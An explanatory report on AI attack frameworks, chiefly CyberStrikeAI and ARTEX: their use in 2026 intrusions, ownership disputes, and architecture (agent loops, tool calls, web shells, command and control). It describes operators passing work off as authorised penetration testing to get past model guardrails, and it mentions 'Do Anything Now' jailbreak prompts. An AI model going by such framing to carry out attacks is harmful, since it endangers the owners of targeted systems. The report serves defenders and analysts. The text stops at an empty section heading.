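# CyberStrikeAI: an AI attack framework and its use alongside ARTEX in 2026 intrusions

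## CyberStrikeAI, ARTEX and what an AI attack framework is

CyberStrikeAI is an open-source program, written in Go, that connects language models to more than 100 security tools so the models can plan and carry out attempts to break into computer systems. A developer based in China published the code in November 2025 for authorised security testing, and attackers also began using it during 2026. A similarly named tool, CyberStrike, is a separate project. On 2 December 2026, the security news site Decipher reported in *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* that attackers had adopted CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, a newer program of the same type, as "key tools in their operations".

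Decipher bases its claim on two documents. It takes a single intrusion, at an internet service provider, from a Microsoft analysis dated 1 December, Maniath and Jasmin's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (2026). The FBI's alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), is about ARTEX.

There is more evidence of attackers using ARTEX than CyberStrikeAI. The FBI reported that a variety of attackers had used ARTEX in campaigns since at least August, against organisations in ten industries. Decipher reports only one break-in involving CyberStrikeAI. Geller (2026), in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*, counted seven further attacks in Microsoft's post, on governments, retailers, railroads and other infrastructure operators. But Geller calls those seven only "likely AI-enabled", and connects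 CyberStrikeAI only to the attack on the internet provider.

Even there, the link is limited. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the provider's compromised machines were in contact with an address that served a CyberStrikeAI console, the web page where an operator (the person or group running the software) sets goals and monitors progress. Microsoft added that this does not show how the operator and the AI divided the work. The two documents therefore make a good case that ARTEX has become a key tool for attackers, but showing the same for CyberStrikeAI requires other evidence.

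### Penetration tests and intrusions

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. For example, a bank might hire testers and agree in writing which systems they may attack and when. The testers try to get in by any means the agreement allows, then report what worked so that the bank's staff can fix the weaknesses.

Most organisations do this at intervals, perhaps once a year. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, points out that an occasional test by people measures resilience only against attackers who work at human speed. ("Super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI.) That is also the commercial argument for automating the tests. Xue Feng, chief executive of ThreatBook, the security company that bought CyberStrikeAI in September, argues in Veloso's *ThreatBook acquires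 CyberStrikeAI in red team push* (2026) that defenders can no longer count on attackers needing time to organise.

The testers' tools work equally well for criminals because the two jobs are technically the same. A scanner that lists the services running on a server sends the same traffic whether or not the server's owner signed a contract, and it cannot detect whether permission was given. CyberStrikeAI's public code page warned users to run it only on systems they owned or had explicit authorisation to test. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) observed that the warning did little to stop attackers. Adding a language model does not solve the problem, since an operator can simply tell it that the job is authorised.

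The ambiguity also makes attackers harder to count. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a criminal campaign that relied on free, legitimate tools, and warns that finding those tools on a network does not by itself indicate a break-in, because professional testers use them every day. The South Korean security company AhnLab found 600 public internet addresses running ARTEX but said it could not class all the addresses connected with the program as belonging to attackers, according to a Japanese news report, 村田 (2026), *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは*.

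Intrusions, authorised or not, tend to go through the same stages. One example is the campaign that AWS described, which ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026. The intruder was a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money.

The first step is reconnaissance, which means finding out what the target has connected to the internet. This intruder scanned for the management pages of FortiGate firewalls, devices that sit at the edge of a company's network and control what passes through. The next step is initial access, or breaking in. The intruder tried commonly reused passwords on firewalls that required only a password, and got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries without a sophisticated exploit. The firewalls' configuration files contained more passwords, which the intruder could use to connect to the networks behind the firewalls.

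To keep access after the first connection ends, an intruder next needs a foothold. On a web server, this is often a web shell, a planted script that lets the intruder run commands remotely. Larger operations also set up command and control, a channel for directing compromised machines.

Post-exploitation covers everything an intruder does after getting in, such as stealing passwords and data. The FortiGate intruder mapped each network from the inside, looked for the servers that manage user accounts and, in the compromises AWS confirmed, took the complete database of login credentials. An intruder can use such credentials to attempt lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same network. The last stage is usually data theft, sometimes followed by ransomware. AWS saw the intruder target backup servers, which extortionists often disable before encrypting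 the original data.

Real intrusions are less orderly than this. In the Microsoft case, data collection and the spread to further servers overlapped. But almost any intrusion involves a lot of reading between actions. A scan may return hundreds of lines, nearly all useless, and someone has to find the one that matters and use it to decide what to try next. An AI attack framework uses a language model to do that reading and make those decisions.

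### What the framework adds to the model

An AI attack framework is software that lets language models plan attacks and run hacking tools, for authorised tests or for crime.

A chatbot on its own receives text and returns text. Someone who asks it how to examine a web server may get a sensible suggestion, but that person then has to run the scan, copy the result back into the conversation and ask what to do next. The FortiGate intruder used commercial AI services in roughly this fashion. On one occasion, AWS found, the intruder gave a model the full internal layout of a victim's network, working credentials included, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach machines that had so far been out of reach. The plans that came back were technically accurate. The trouble started when conditions on the network differed from the plan, because the intruder lacked the skill to adapt and generally moved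 on to an easier victim. (Chat-style advice was not the only AI to hand: Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports CyberStrikeAI running on a server from the same campaign.)

A framework removes the person from the middle of that exchange. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, explains how the parts fit together in ARTEX. The operator enters a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents perform them using security tools. (An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next.) The framework records the machines, findings and progress in a shared graph, a kind of map. The planner then sets new tasks based on what the workers found, and the cycle repeats.

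The framework keeps a shared record because a language model retains nothing from earlier requests except what the surrounding software sends it again. An intrusion produces more output than is practical to send with every request, but a password found early may open a server found much later. The framework stores such findings so it can send them to the model when they become useful.

AhnLab tested the whole cycle on an isolated network. Its researchers gave ARTEX little more than an instruction to break into the target and attack nothing else. 村田 reports that ARTEX then used a web server's file-upload feature, among other means, to run commands on the machine remotely, with no further human help. The test shows that the software can get from an objective to a break-in on its own, but one success on a test network doesn't show how often it would get into a well-defended company.

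Older toolkits ran attacks automatically, but people chose which ones to use. The best known, Metasploit, dates from 2003 and is essentially a large library of ready-made attacks. A tester picks one, fills in the details of the target and runs it. Scripts can chain attacks together, but only along branches written in advance. When a step fails for a reason the script's author did not foresee, a person has to work out why. An AI attack framework sends the error message back to the model, which can propose a different account, tool or route.

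AI attack frameworks use many of the same tools as conventional penetration testing. Those that Cisco Talos has tracked run free scanners that testers already had, and add commercial services such as internet-mapping databases and collections of leaked passwords. The FortiGate intruder also planned to use Meterpreter, Metasploit's post-exploitation component, alongside the AI.

The model is a replaceable part of these frameworks. According to the FBI, ARTEX does not include one. Operators connect it to an outside provider, and the models the FBI lists include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi. CyberStrikeAI also supports multiple models, ThreatBook told Veloso. This makes the frameworks harder to control through the companies that supply the models, because an operator whose account is closed for abuse can switch to another model. Existing frameworks can also use improved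 models with little or no change to their code.

*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes ARTEX as able to turn any large language model into a powerful hacking tool. "Any" is probably too strong, because the framework supplies tools, memory and a loop but still relies on the model for judgement. With a poor model, a fast loop mostly produces mistakes faster.

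CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX are two of many AI attack frameworks. Cisco Talos also names PentAGI, which has a web console for following the agents' work; HexStrike AI, which connects to AI coding assistants; and Hephaestus, which operators control through the messaging app Telegram.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is an autonomous penetration testing tool written in Go. A Chinese-speaking developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI and Cisco Talos (Greig gives August), and presented it as a project for study and research. Attackers were using it within weeks. On 8 October the developer stopped updating it and took it off GitHub, saying that the tool was for authorised testing and that its author had no connection with the attacks. The removal had little effect because other people had already made forks, which are independent copies of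 a public code project that survive if the original disappears. The FBI reported in November that these and other copies were still spreading.

### CyberStrikeAI in 2026

CyberStrikeAI is about eight months older than ARTEX. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, dates the first code in its GitHub project to 8 November 2025 and saw few servers running it at the time. The main public events since then are these:

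- **11 January to 18 February:** The FortiGate campaign takes place, with CyberStrikeAI on one of the intruder's servers.
- **20 January to 26 February:** Team Cymru observes 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI.
- **20 February:** Amazon publishes its account of the FortiGate campaign, a date given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*.
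- **Late September:** ThreatBook buys CyberStrikeAI.
- **November:** The Russian security company Kaspersky reports post-exploitation with CyberStrikeAI at educational organisations in Africa and Latin America.
- **Late November:** Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warn of automated attacks with agentic tools, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX among them, as The Hacker News reports.
- **26 November:** ThreatBook withdraws the open-source version because of its use in attacks, though forks remain.
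- **1 December:** Microsoft publishes its analysis of the intrusion at the internet provider.
- **2 December:** Decipher names CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX as key tools for attackers.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about who uses CyberStrikeAI, and for what, comes from several kinds of sources, each useful for different things. Public records, such as company announcements and the developer's GitHub profile, are the best evidence of who controlled the program and when. The code and its documentation show what the program can do, which may be much more than any operator has done with it.

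Network traffic can show that a particular server was in contact with a particular target. Team Cymru used it to match a server running CyberStrikeAI to connections with FortiGate firewalls. Such records contain little about what passed over the connection. The best source for the operator's intentions is a server that an attacker has carelessly left open, with instructions and working files still on it. Victims' logs are most useful for establishing the order of events on the attacked machines, sometimes to the minute.

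Internet scans show how many instances of a framework (copies running on a server) anyone could reach on a given day, including those run by honest testers. Official assessments draw on reports from victims, who often tell only the authorities, so these assessments are the best guide to how far the problem extends beyond the published cases.

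## Who built CyberStrikeAI, who bought it and why it was withdrawn

CyberStrikeAI's developer uses the name Ed1s0nZ on GitHub. Team Cymru investigated the account in early 2026, after finding the program on a server from the FortiGate campaign. Its findings, published in March, place the developer in China but don't give a real name. The program appears to be largely one person's work, according to Klaas Meinke, head of AI at the security company Hadrian, in SC Media's *AI didn’t reinvent hacking, but tools like CyberStrikeAI sure changed it*.

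### The developer's other projects

The account that published CyberStrikeAI in November 2025 held at least six other projects, which The Hacker News (2026) listed in March. PrivHunterAI is the most similar to CyberStrikeAI in design. It sits between a tester's browser and a website, and uses models such as Kimi, DeepSeek and GPT to look for flaws that let a user do more than their account should allow. InfiltrateX scans for the same kind of flaw.

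Some of the projects are for defence. VigilantEye checks databases for exposed phone numbers and identity card numbers, and sends an alert through WeChat Work, a business messaging app, when it finds a possible leak. Another, watermark-tool, adds invisible marks to documents, which can help a company trace who leaked one.

ChatGPTJailbreak, a collection of prompts for tricking ChatGPT into ignoring its rules, is harder to defend. One example is telling it to enter a "Do Anything Now" mode. Such prompts have circulated widely since soon after ChatGPT came out, so publishing a few more probably did little harm. The worst of the six is banana_blackmail, which is ransomware. Security teams sometimes write ransomware to test their own defences, but publishing it also gives criminals the code.

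Team Cymru, which listed only three of the six projects, took them as a sign of "interest in exploitation activity". That seems right, though most penetration testers share that interest. None of the projects is evidence of a link to the government.

### The case for "some ties" to the Chinese government

Team Cymru concludes from the developer's GitHub activity that Ed1s0nZ "has some ties to the Chinese government", partly through contact with private firms that work with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. It refers to "firms" but names only one, Knownsec. Its other evidence is an award that the developer received from a government database of software flaws and later stopped mentioning.

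The contact with Knownsec dates from 19 December 2025, six weeks after the first code. On that day Ed1s0nZ posted CyberStrikeAI to the Starlink Project, a public collection of security tools that Knownsec's research team, Knownsec 404, maintains. (It has nothing to do with the satellites.)

There is good evidence that Knownsec itself works for the Chinese state. Late in 2025 a leak exposed more than 12,000 of Knownsec's internal documents. According to The Hacker News, they included lists of government customers, hacking tools, stolen South Korean call logs and information about critical infrastructure in Taiwan. DomainTools, a company that researches internet infrastructure, analysed the leak in January and called Knownsec a "state-aligned cyber contractor". It believes Knownsec is a real security company with a hidden organisation inside it that works for the army and the intelligence services.

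The evidence that Ed1s0nZ works with Knownsec is much weaker. The developer of a free tool wants people to use it, and a well-known Chinese collection of security tools is an obvious place to advertise. A developer could post there without having any relationship with Knownsec's hidden side or even knowing that it existed, although the leak was public by then and a well-informed security specialist may well have known. Team Cymru does not report that Knownsec paid for the program, contributed code or supplied targets, which would be stronger evidence that they work together.

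The award is stronger evidence, because the developer seems to have given something to a body under China's intelligence ministry and received something in return. On 5 January 2026, Ed1s0nZ added a line to the GitHub profile about a second-level contribution award for individuals from the 2024 reward programme of the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD). The Ministry of State Security oversees this database, to which researchers can report software flaws.

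Team Cymru suggests that the reward programme "arguably" exists so that the Chinese authorities can collect zero-days before anyone discloses them. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed, which makes it valuable to an intelligence service. The suspicion has some support, because researchers at Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, found that CNNVD takes longer to publish severe flaws than mild ones. That delay would give state hackers time to use a severe flaw before defenders hear of it, although severe flaws may simply take longer to check.

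If the award is genuine, Ed1s0nZ probably reported flaws that ended up with the intelligence ministry. The only evidence Team Cymru cites for the award is the developer's own profile, but people have little reason to invent a second-level prize. The reporting could be innocent, since researchers report flaws for money and recognition, and a national award looks good on a CV. Ed1s0nZ could have chosen the similarly named CNVD, another Chinese database, which the ministry doesn't oversee, instead of CNNVD. But a researcher might report to either or both without thinking much about who is behind them. The award was for 2024, before CyberStrikeAI existed, so it can't have been a reward for building it.

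The developer later removed the line about the award. Team Cymru first describes the removal as "potentially" an effort to cover up the connection, but by the end of the same post says it "points to an active effort to obscure these state ties", likely to keep the program usable as its popularity grew. Team Cymru gives no further evidence for the stronger wording. A developer whose program was attracting foreign users might well want to hide a link to Chinese intelligence, but one with nothing to hide might also remove the line for fear that foreigners would draw the same conclusion as Team Cymru.

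Removing the award from the profile was also a rather poor way to hide it. The award was mentioned in a file that GitHub displays as the user's profile, and GitHub normally keeps earlier versions of such files public.

The closest Ed1s0nZ has come to a reply is a general statement, quoted by The Hacker News, that "everything shared here is purely for research and learning". It does not mention Knownsec or the award. It also provides little evidence about the software, because developers of security tools commonly attach such statements to their work regardless of how they expect people to use it.

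### Ties are not direction

Team Cymru's evidence makes it likely that the developer has had some contact with organisations that serve the Chinese state. "Some ties" is a fair description of that contact, but it falls far short of showing that the state directs attacks with CyberStrikeAI. Evidence of direction would be something like a contract for the program, instructions to the people running it, or a series of victims that only an intelligence service would care about.

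Team Cymru does not claim to have any of this. It does say that the developer's contacts suggest a "high likelihood" that hacking groups backed by the Chinese state may use the program. That could easily happen, but the contacts are weak evidence for it. Until November anyone could download CyberStrikeAI for free, so a state group had no need to know its developer. Chinese state groups have used Cobalt Strike, a commercial American attack toolkit, for years, and nobody takes this as evidence that its makers work for the Chinese government.

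The theory also doesn't fit well with the one attacker researchers had connected with CyberStrikeAI by March, the FortiGate intruder, who spoke Russian and was probably after money. Many of the servers running the program were in China, Singapore and Hong Kong, but Team Cymru itself says this is to be expected when the program's author speaks Chinese.

Some press coverage went beyond Team Cymru's evidence. SC Media reported in a news brief that the findings showed CyberStrikeAI itself "to be associated with Chinese state-sponsored cyber operations". Team Cymru's evidence was about the contacts of the tool's author, and its remark about state groups was a prediction.

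### ThreatBook buys the project

ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. The company, founded in 2015 and based in China, sells threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods that helps customers detect them. By 10 October, the project had moved from Ed1s0nZ's GitHub account to a different one, as shown in an archived copy linked by The Hacker News. Veloso's report on the purchase doesn't include the price or whether the developer joined the company.

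ThreatBook wanted the program for its red team business, which carries out simulated attacks for customers. It planned an enterprise edition that would run entirely inside the customer's network and keep the data there. The edition would record everything the agents did and let the customer set permissions for each action. A trial had already begun in mainland China, with the rest of the Asia-Pacific region to follow in November.

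It also promised to keep the open-source version, continue investing in it and add controls against misuse. ThreatBook counted more than 2,300 networks where the program was already running.

The promised controls were always going to be difficult to enforce in open-source software. Permissions and records make sense in the enterprise edition because the customer wants them. A bank's security manager, for example, needs to know what the agents did on the bank's servers and may want to approve the riskier steps. A criminal wants to avoid such controls and, when the source code is public, can delete the lines that enforce them or ask a language model to do so. The open-source version already had passwords and activity logs, according to CSO Online's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* (2026), but these protect and inform whoever runs the program, not the target.

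ThreatBook must have known about the problem, because Team Cymru had tied the program to the FortiGate break-ins in March, more than six months before the purchase. At that time, David Shipley of the Canadian company Beauceron Security told CSO Online that it was "irresponsible" to release such a capable tool to the public, and compared the step up from older tools to going "from muskets to AK-47s". He also worried that lawmakers would overreact and harm honest research.

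In October, ThreatBook's Xue Feng took the other side, arguing that such capabilities should not be "confined solely to cybercriminals, APT groups and saboteurs" (APT groups are skilled, persistent hacking groups, often working for a state). If attackers will have automated tools anyway, defenders need them too, to find the same weaknesses first.

I think both arguments have something to them, and which is stronger depends on who gains more from free access.

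### Two months later

On 26 November, about two months after taking over CyberStrikeAI, ThreatBook announced that it was discontinuing the open-source version with immediate effect. It had permanently removed the program and related projects from GitHub and similar sites. The company said it did this because attackers around the world were increasingly using AI penetration testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI.

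Reports of abuse continued while ThreatBook owned the project. CyberStrikeAI was used in the October attacks on Japan, and the Kaspersky report and the Italian and Swiss warnings followed in November. Since the misuse was public knowledge before the purchase, the most likely explanation for ThreatBook's change of mind is that there was now much more of it, and that the project now belonged to a company with a reputation to protect rather than a pseudonymous developer.

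ThreatBook also had a commercial reason to close the free version, which competed with the replacement it was selling. The announcement presents that replacement, the closed-source enterprise edition CyberStrikeAI Pro, as the successor with more advanced features. The commercial motive doesn't make the company's stated concern about abuse false.

ThreatBook still offers the enterprise edition as part of RedAgents, for "verified enterprises only". Selling to known customers lets ThreatBook refuse suspicious buyers, and keeping the source code private makes the controls harder to remove. The vetting should stop an anonymous criminal, but a state contractor such as Knownsec could pass if ThreatBook checks only that the buyer is a real company.

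Closed products also sometimes reach people who didn't buy them. Criminals got hold of Cobalt Strike, for example, through pirated copies. Meinke groups CyberStrikeAI with Cobalt Strike, Metasploit, BloodHound and Sliver, older security tools that attackers adopted, and writes that their makers sold them commercially partly to keep them from criminals. That is true of Cobalt Strike but not of Sliver, which has always been free.

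### What removal from GitHub can and cannot do

With the project removed, ThreatBook will release no more updates, and newcomers no longer have an obvious, trustworthy place to get the program. This probably matters most for the least skilled attackers. It should matter more with time, because model providers change how programs connect to their services and the security tools change too, so somebody has to keep a fork working. An operator with a good coding model can have it do much of that job.

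Withdrawing CyberStrikeAI does not affect copies that people already have, and existing instances keep running on their operators' own servers. The project had more than 1,300 forks, and The Hacker News found independent ones still accessible four days after the announcement. GitHub could remove those too, but copies on other sites and private computers would remain.

ThreatBook probably can't use copyright against the forks either, because open-source licences let anyone copy, change and share the code, and an owner generally can't revoke that permission for versions already released. ThreatBook can publish future versions on stricter terms, but that has little effect on the old code.

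ARTEX is a discouraging precedent for withdrawing CyberStrikeAI, because its removal from GitHub did not stop new people from installing it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers identified 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles, about nine in ten of which first appeared after the removal. ARTEX was only about three months old at the time, so it might have spread even faster had it stayed up.

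Meinke also warned in March that a skilled criminal could adapt CyberStrikeAI and sell the result privately to less technical criminals. The withdrawal of the free official version makes selling such variants somewhat more attractive. Defenders would also find private variants harder to study than a public project whose every change they could read.

ThreatBook warned users to be "vigilant of forks that appear elsewhere and question their safety and reliability". The company has an interest in steering people towards its own product, but the advice is sound. Whoever maintains a fork can add a hidden function, and a program that collects passwords and records a network's weak points is an unusually good place to put one. The Hacker News had reported on a backdoored package of ARTEX earlier in November. A tester who installed a similarly backdoored copy of CyberStrikeAI could unknowingly give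 a stranger access to a client's systems.

Honest testers therefore have more reason than criminals to avoid the forks, because a backdoor could endanger a client's network and the tester's livelihood, whereas a criminal may lose some stolen data. Large companies can apply for the enterprise edition. A small charity or school that can't pay for it, or that ThreatBook won't verify, has to trust an unknown maintainer, check the code itself or use a different tool to test its defences.

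## What the software automates, according to its code and documentation

Anyone who kept a fork of CyberStrikeAI has roughly the program its developer described in the README, the introductory file of a public code project. The fullest description is in a June 2026 copy of Ed1s0nZ's *CyberStrikeAI*. An earlier copy of the README, whose last entry is dated 1 January, ten days before the FortiGate campaign began, describes a much simpler program.

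### A console, a model and a list of tools

CyberStrikeAI runs as a server on the operator's own computer or a rented one. The operator opens it in a browser, logs in with a password and types instructions into a chat window. Much of the program is this interface. In January, 45% of the code was Go, and nearly all the rest was in web languages.

The language model usually runs on an outside provider's servers. The operator chooses a model by entering an access key, the provider's web address and the model's name. The software works with any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, which many competitors have copied. Ed1s0nZ gives GPT, Claude and DeepSeek as examples.

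CyberStrikeAI contains a short text file, which Ed1s0nZ calls a recipe, for each of the "100+ security tools", but it doesn't contain most of the tools themselves. A recipe names the tool, lists its options and explains in ordinary language what it is for. The operator installs the tools separately, and when one is missing the program skips it or substitutes another. Adding a tool means writing another recipe, which takes little or no programming.

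The list covers every stage of an intrusion, from network scanners to password crackers and post-exploitation kits. Most of the tools are free programs that testers know well, such as the network scanner Nmap. Some are mainly for defence, such as checks for badly configured cloud accounts and programs for examining a computer after a break-in. A few general tools let the model create files and run commands on the machine that hosts CyberStrikeAI, so it can also write and run tools beyond the hundred on the list.

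### From a goal to a tool call

In the simplest mode, one agent does all the work. The framework sends the model the operator's goal and descriptions of the available tools, and the model chooses one step at a time without needing a complete plan at the start. An optional add-on gives it a task list to fill in and tick off.

Most of the sample goals in the README are much narrower than "break into this network". They include scanning a single address and checking a website for hidden folders and outdated software. Another is to list an organisation's web addresses and then run a named scanner on the results, a task where the human has already worked out both steps. The program also accepts broader goals. Decipher, relaying Microsoft's analysis, describes it as turning "high-level objectives" into sequences of tool use. The outcome depends more on the model's judgement when the goal is broader.

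The operator can steer that judgement by picking one of about a dozen roles, such as web application scanning or cloud auditing. A role adds standing instructions to the operator's messages and can restrict the agent to certain tools. The software also has more than 20 "skills", packs of written guidance on particular subjects. The agent is given only their names at first and loads a skill's full text when needed, which keeps its requests to the model short.

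The instructions for CyberStrikeAI's penetration testing role describe the model as a professional tester who should examine the target thoroughly, and they don't mention permission. This built-in wording may make some models more willing to help. The FBI reported in its alert on ARTEX that DeepSeek's Flash models, the ones attackers used most, had no observable guardrails when operators similarly presented the work as penetration testing.

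CyberStrikeAI calls its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting language models to other software. A program that follows MCP first lists the available tools, describing each one and the inputs it requires, such as a target address. The model requests a tool by writing its name and inputs in a fixed format. The framework then runs the tool and sends the output back as text.

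Because other products already follow the MCP standard, operators can plug in tools that other people have packaged for it. Coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code can also call CyberStrikeAI's tools, so operators can work from those assistants instead of the console.

When a tool returns a very long result, CyberStrikeAI saves the full output to disk and gives the model a summary and the file's location so it can look up details later. It does much the same with the older parts of a long conversation. This saves money and keeps the model focused on recent events, but if a summary omits an important line, little would prompt the model to open the file.

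By June the program also had a "project blackboard" that stores facts such as targets and notes on how to log in. The program automatically adds these facts to later conversations.

### Dividing the work among agents

The June version can also split a job among several agents in one of three ways. In "deep" mode, a coordinator breaks the goal into tasks and gives them to sub-agents, which report back. In "plan-execute" mode, one agent writes a plan, another carries it out, and a third revises it as results come in. In "supervisor" mode, a lead agent hands work to specialists and decides when the job is finished. The multi-agent feature is optional and is switched off in the sample configuration.

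The agents may all run on the same model. A text file of instructions makes each one a specialist, so an operator can create a new agent by writing a few paragraphs. An attacker's deployment that came to light in October had 44 agents, but the number of agents mostly reflects how someone divided up the instructions and is a poor measure of how much the system can do.

Dividing the work reduces the text each agent has to process. Each sub-agent starts with a short history that contains only its own task, and the coordinator receives a finding instead of thousands of lines of scanner output. Delegation also adds a source of error, because if the coordinator describes a task badly, a sub-agent may do the wrong thing, even if it does it well.

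Ed1s0nZ built all three arrangements from ready-made parts in Eino, a free toolkit for building AI agents in Go. Eino comes from CloudWeGo, an open-source project of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and developers can also use it for customer service or office work. A competent programmer could use Eino to build the same kind of coordination, even without access to a fork, so CyberStrikeAI is easier to replace than its long list of features might suggest.

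### When a step fails

CyberStrikeAI can recover from some failures unrelated to the target. It can resend a request if the model provider's service fails briefly, and it can resume from a saved checkpoint after a crash. Both features are ordinary in software that has to run for hours.

When a tool runs but fails, for instance because a scan times out or a server rejects text in the wrong encoding, the model can read the error, change the settings and try again without waiting for the operator. Decipher calls this "self-healing", though it comes mostly from the way an agent works rather than from a special component. Microsoft saw such retries in the intrusion at the internet provider.

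A retry only helps if the model has correctly identified why the last attempt failed. Otherwise it can keep adjusting the wrong setting, and every attempt costs money and gives the target's defenders another chance to notice the attack. Operators can limit the number of steps an agent takes and pause or stop a long scan.

### Web shells and command and control

The June version has two features that a scanner would not need, because they are for use after someone has exploited a weakness to gain access.

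The first is a web shell manager. It stores each shell's address and password, and gives the operator a command line and a file browser for the server where the shell is planted. Testers and criminals have had such programs for many years. CyberStrikeAI adds a chat tab, in which an agent uses the shell on the operator's behalf and keeps a separate conversation history for each shell. An operator can ask in plain words what a server is for and leave the agent to look through the files.

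The other is a built-in command and control system. It manages machines that run an implant, a small program that collects instructions from the operator's server. The server keeps a list of these machines, each one's queued tasks and the results. Agents can use the system through MCP, like any other tool, so in principle the same agent could scan a network and then direct a compromised machine inside it. With separate programs, a person would usually have to transfer information between them.

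Both features have legitimate uses. Red teams plant web shells and implants to find out how far an intruder could get and whether the client's staff would notice. But an ordinary test often stops once the tester has shown a weakness is real, so these features are more useful to red teams and criminals than to a company checking its own website. Ed1s0nZ tells users to use the command and control system only in laboratories and "fully authorized engagements".

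### Records and replay

CyberStrikeAI saves every conversation and every use of a tool in a database on the operator's server. A model then reads each conversation and draws what Ed1s0nZ calls an attack chain, a diagram of the targets, tools and weaknesses and the connections between them. The operator can replay the chain step by step and export it. CyberStrikeAI also lists weaknesses separately, each with a severity, from critical to informational, and a status such as "confirmed", "fixed" or "false positive".

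The record of the agent's actions is one of the program's best features for an honest tester. If a client's server crashes at 3 p.m., the tester can look up exactly what the agent was doing then. Criminals have much less use for this record, and it becomes evidence against them if investigators obtain the server that stores it.

The log is still only as trustworthy as the operator, who controls the database and could edit or delete it. This limits the project's claim, quoted by The Hacker News, to be an "auditable workspace". A client who doubts a tester can compare the log with those on the client's own systems.

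### Human approval

The January README doesn't list any approval steps. The operator could stop a task, but the agent did not have to ask before starting one. By June, the operator could make the agent wait for permission before using a tool, and could exempt chosen tools. Pending requests appear on a separate page of the console. Riskier command and control tasks can go through the same approval process.

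Some exemptions from approval are listed in the chat window's sidebar and others in a central file, and removing a tool from the sidebar doesn't remove it from the file. A tester who wants a dangerous tool to require approval again has to check both.

Approval steps, like the program's passwords and logs, help a careful operator but don't protect the target from a malicious one. The README also doesn't describe a setting that restricts the tools to an agreed list of addresses. A tester can state the limits in the goal, as AhnLab did when it told ARTEX to attack only the target, but then has to rely on the model to follow them.

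### An example: testing a practice server

Suppose a training company keeps a deliberately weak practice server on an isolated network and hires a tester to examine it with CyberStrikeAI. This invented example uses features from the June README.

The company agrees to a test of this one server, on condition that nobody alters or copies any data. The tester first picks a model and the web application scanning role, and requires approval for everything except two scanners. Then the tester types the goal, which is to find this server's weaknesses, change nothing and report back.

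The model first requests a network scan to find out what the server runs. The output shows a website and a database. The database requires a password, so the model requests a scan of the website instead. That scan times out. The model treats the error as a sign that the small server is probably overloaded, and requests the same scan at a slower pace.

The second scan returns 40 possible problems. The model saves the most time here, by doing sorting that a person would find dull. It classifies most of the problems as harmless and flags two: the website's software is several years old, and a folder of backups seems to be open to any visitor.

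To check the folder, the model requests a download of one of the backups. The download needs approval, so the agent waits. The tester refuses because the company has ruled out copying data. The model then requests only a list of the file names. The tester approves, and the list confirms that the folder is open.

The model records both weaknesses and rates the old software as critical. The tester doubts this, checks, and finds that the company has already fixed that version's known flaws without changing the version number. The tester marks the finding as a false positive, keeps the one about the backups, exports the results and writes the final report.

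In this test the model chose which tools to use, the order of the work, how to respond to the failed scan and which findings to pursue. The tester decided what the test could touch, whether to allow the one risky step and what to tell the company. If the tester had switched approvals off, the agent would probably have downloaded the backup. The tester had only told it not to change anything, which didn't rule out copying a file from the server.

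### What changed during 2026

Within nine days of the first code, the program had a password-protected console, connections to outside MCP tools and the attack chain diagram. The knowledge base, a searchable collection of security notes for the agent, followed in December. Task queues, which the program works through one task at a time, were added on New Year's Day.

The two copies of the README show how much Ed1s0nZ added in the months that followed:

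| Feature | 1 January 2026 | June 2026 copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packaged security tools | More than 100 | More than 100, the same published list |
| Task queues, logs and replay | Yes | Yes |
| Roles and skills | Not listed | Yes |
| Several agents on one job | Not listed | Yes, in three arrangements |
| Web shell manager | Not listed | Yes |
| Command and control | Not listed | Yes |
| Human approval | Not listed | Optional |
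| Installation | Several manual steps | One script does most of the work |

Roles and skills were the first of these features to appear. In its report on the FortiGate server, Team Cymru quoted a description of the software that mentioned them but not web shells or command and control. The FortiGate intruder therefore probably had a version without those last two features, and the later attackers had a considerably more capable program.

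A profile of the project by the software agency dev.co gives version 1.6.51, released on 6 July, as the latest and lists a visual workflow editor among its features. By the time ThreatBook withdrew the program in November, the project's one-sentence description had come to include "human oversight".

The published tool list is identical in the two copies. Ed1s0nZ spent those months mostly on the software around the tools, which governs how agents divide up work, what they remember and how they keep control of a machine after a break-in. This fits the view of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). CISA finds that frameworks like CyberStrikeAI leave attackers' techniques and the flaws they exploit unchanged, but let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try a wider variety of routes into each.

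A patch that stops a human with a scanner also stops an agent with the same scanner, which is encouraging for defenders. But many organisations have got by with weaknesses that no human attacker had time to find. A small firm with an open backup folder may have been safe for years because nobody looked at it, and agents can now check such firms with little human effort.

### No published success rate

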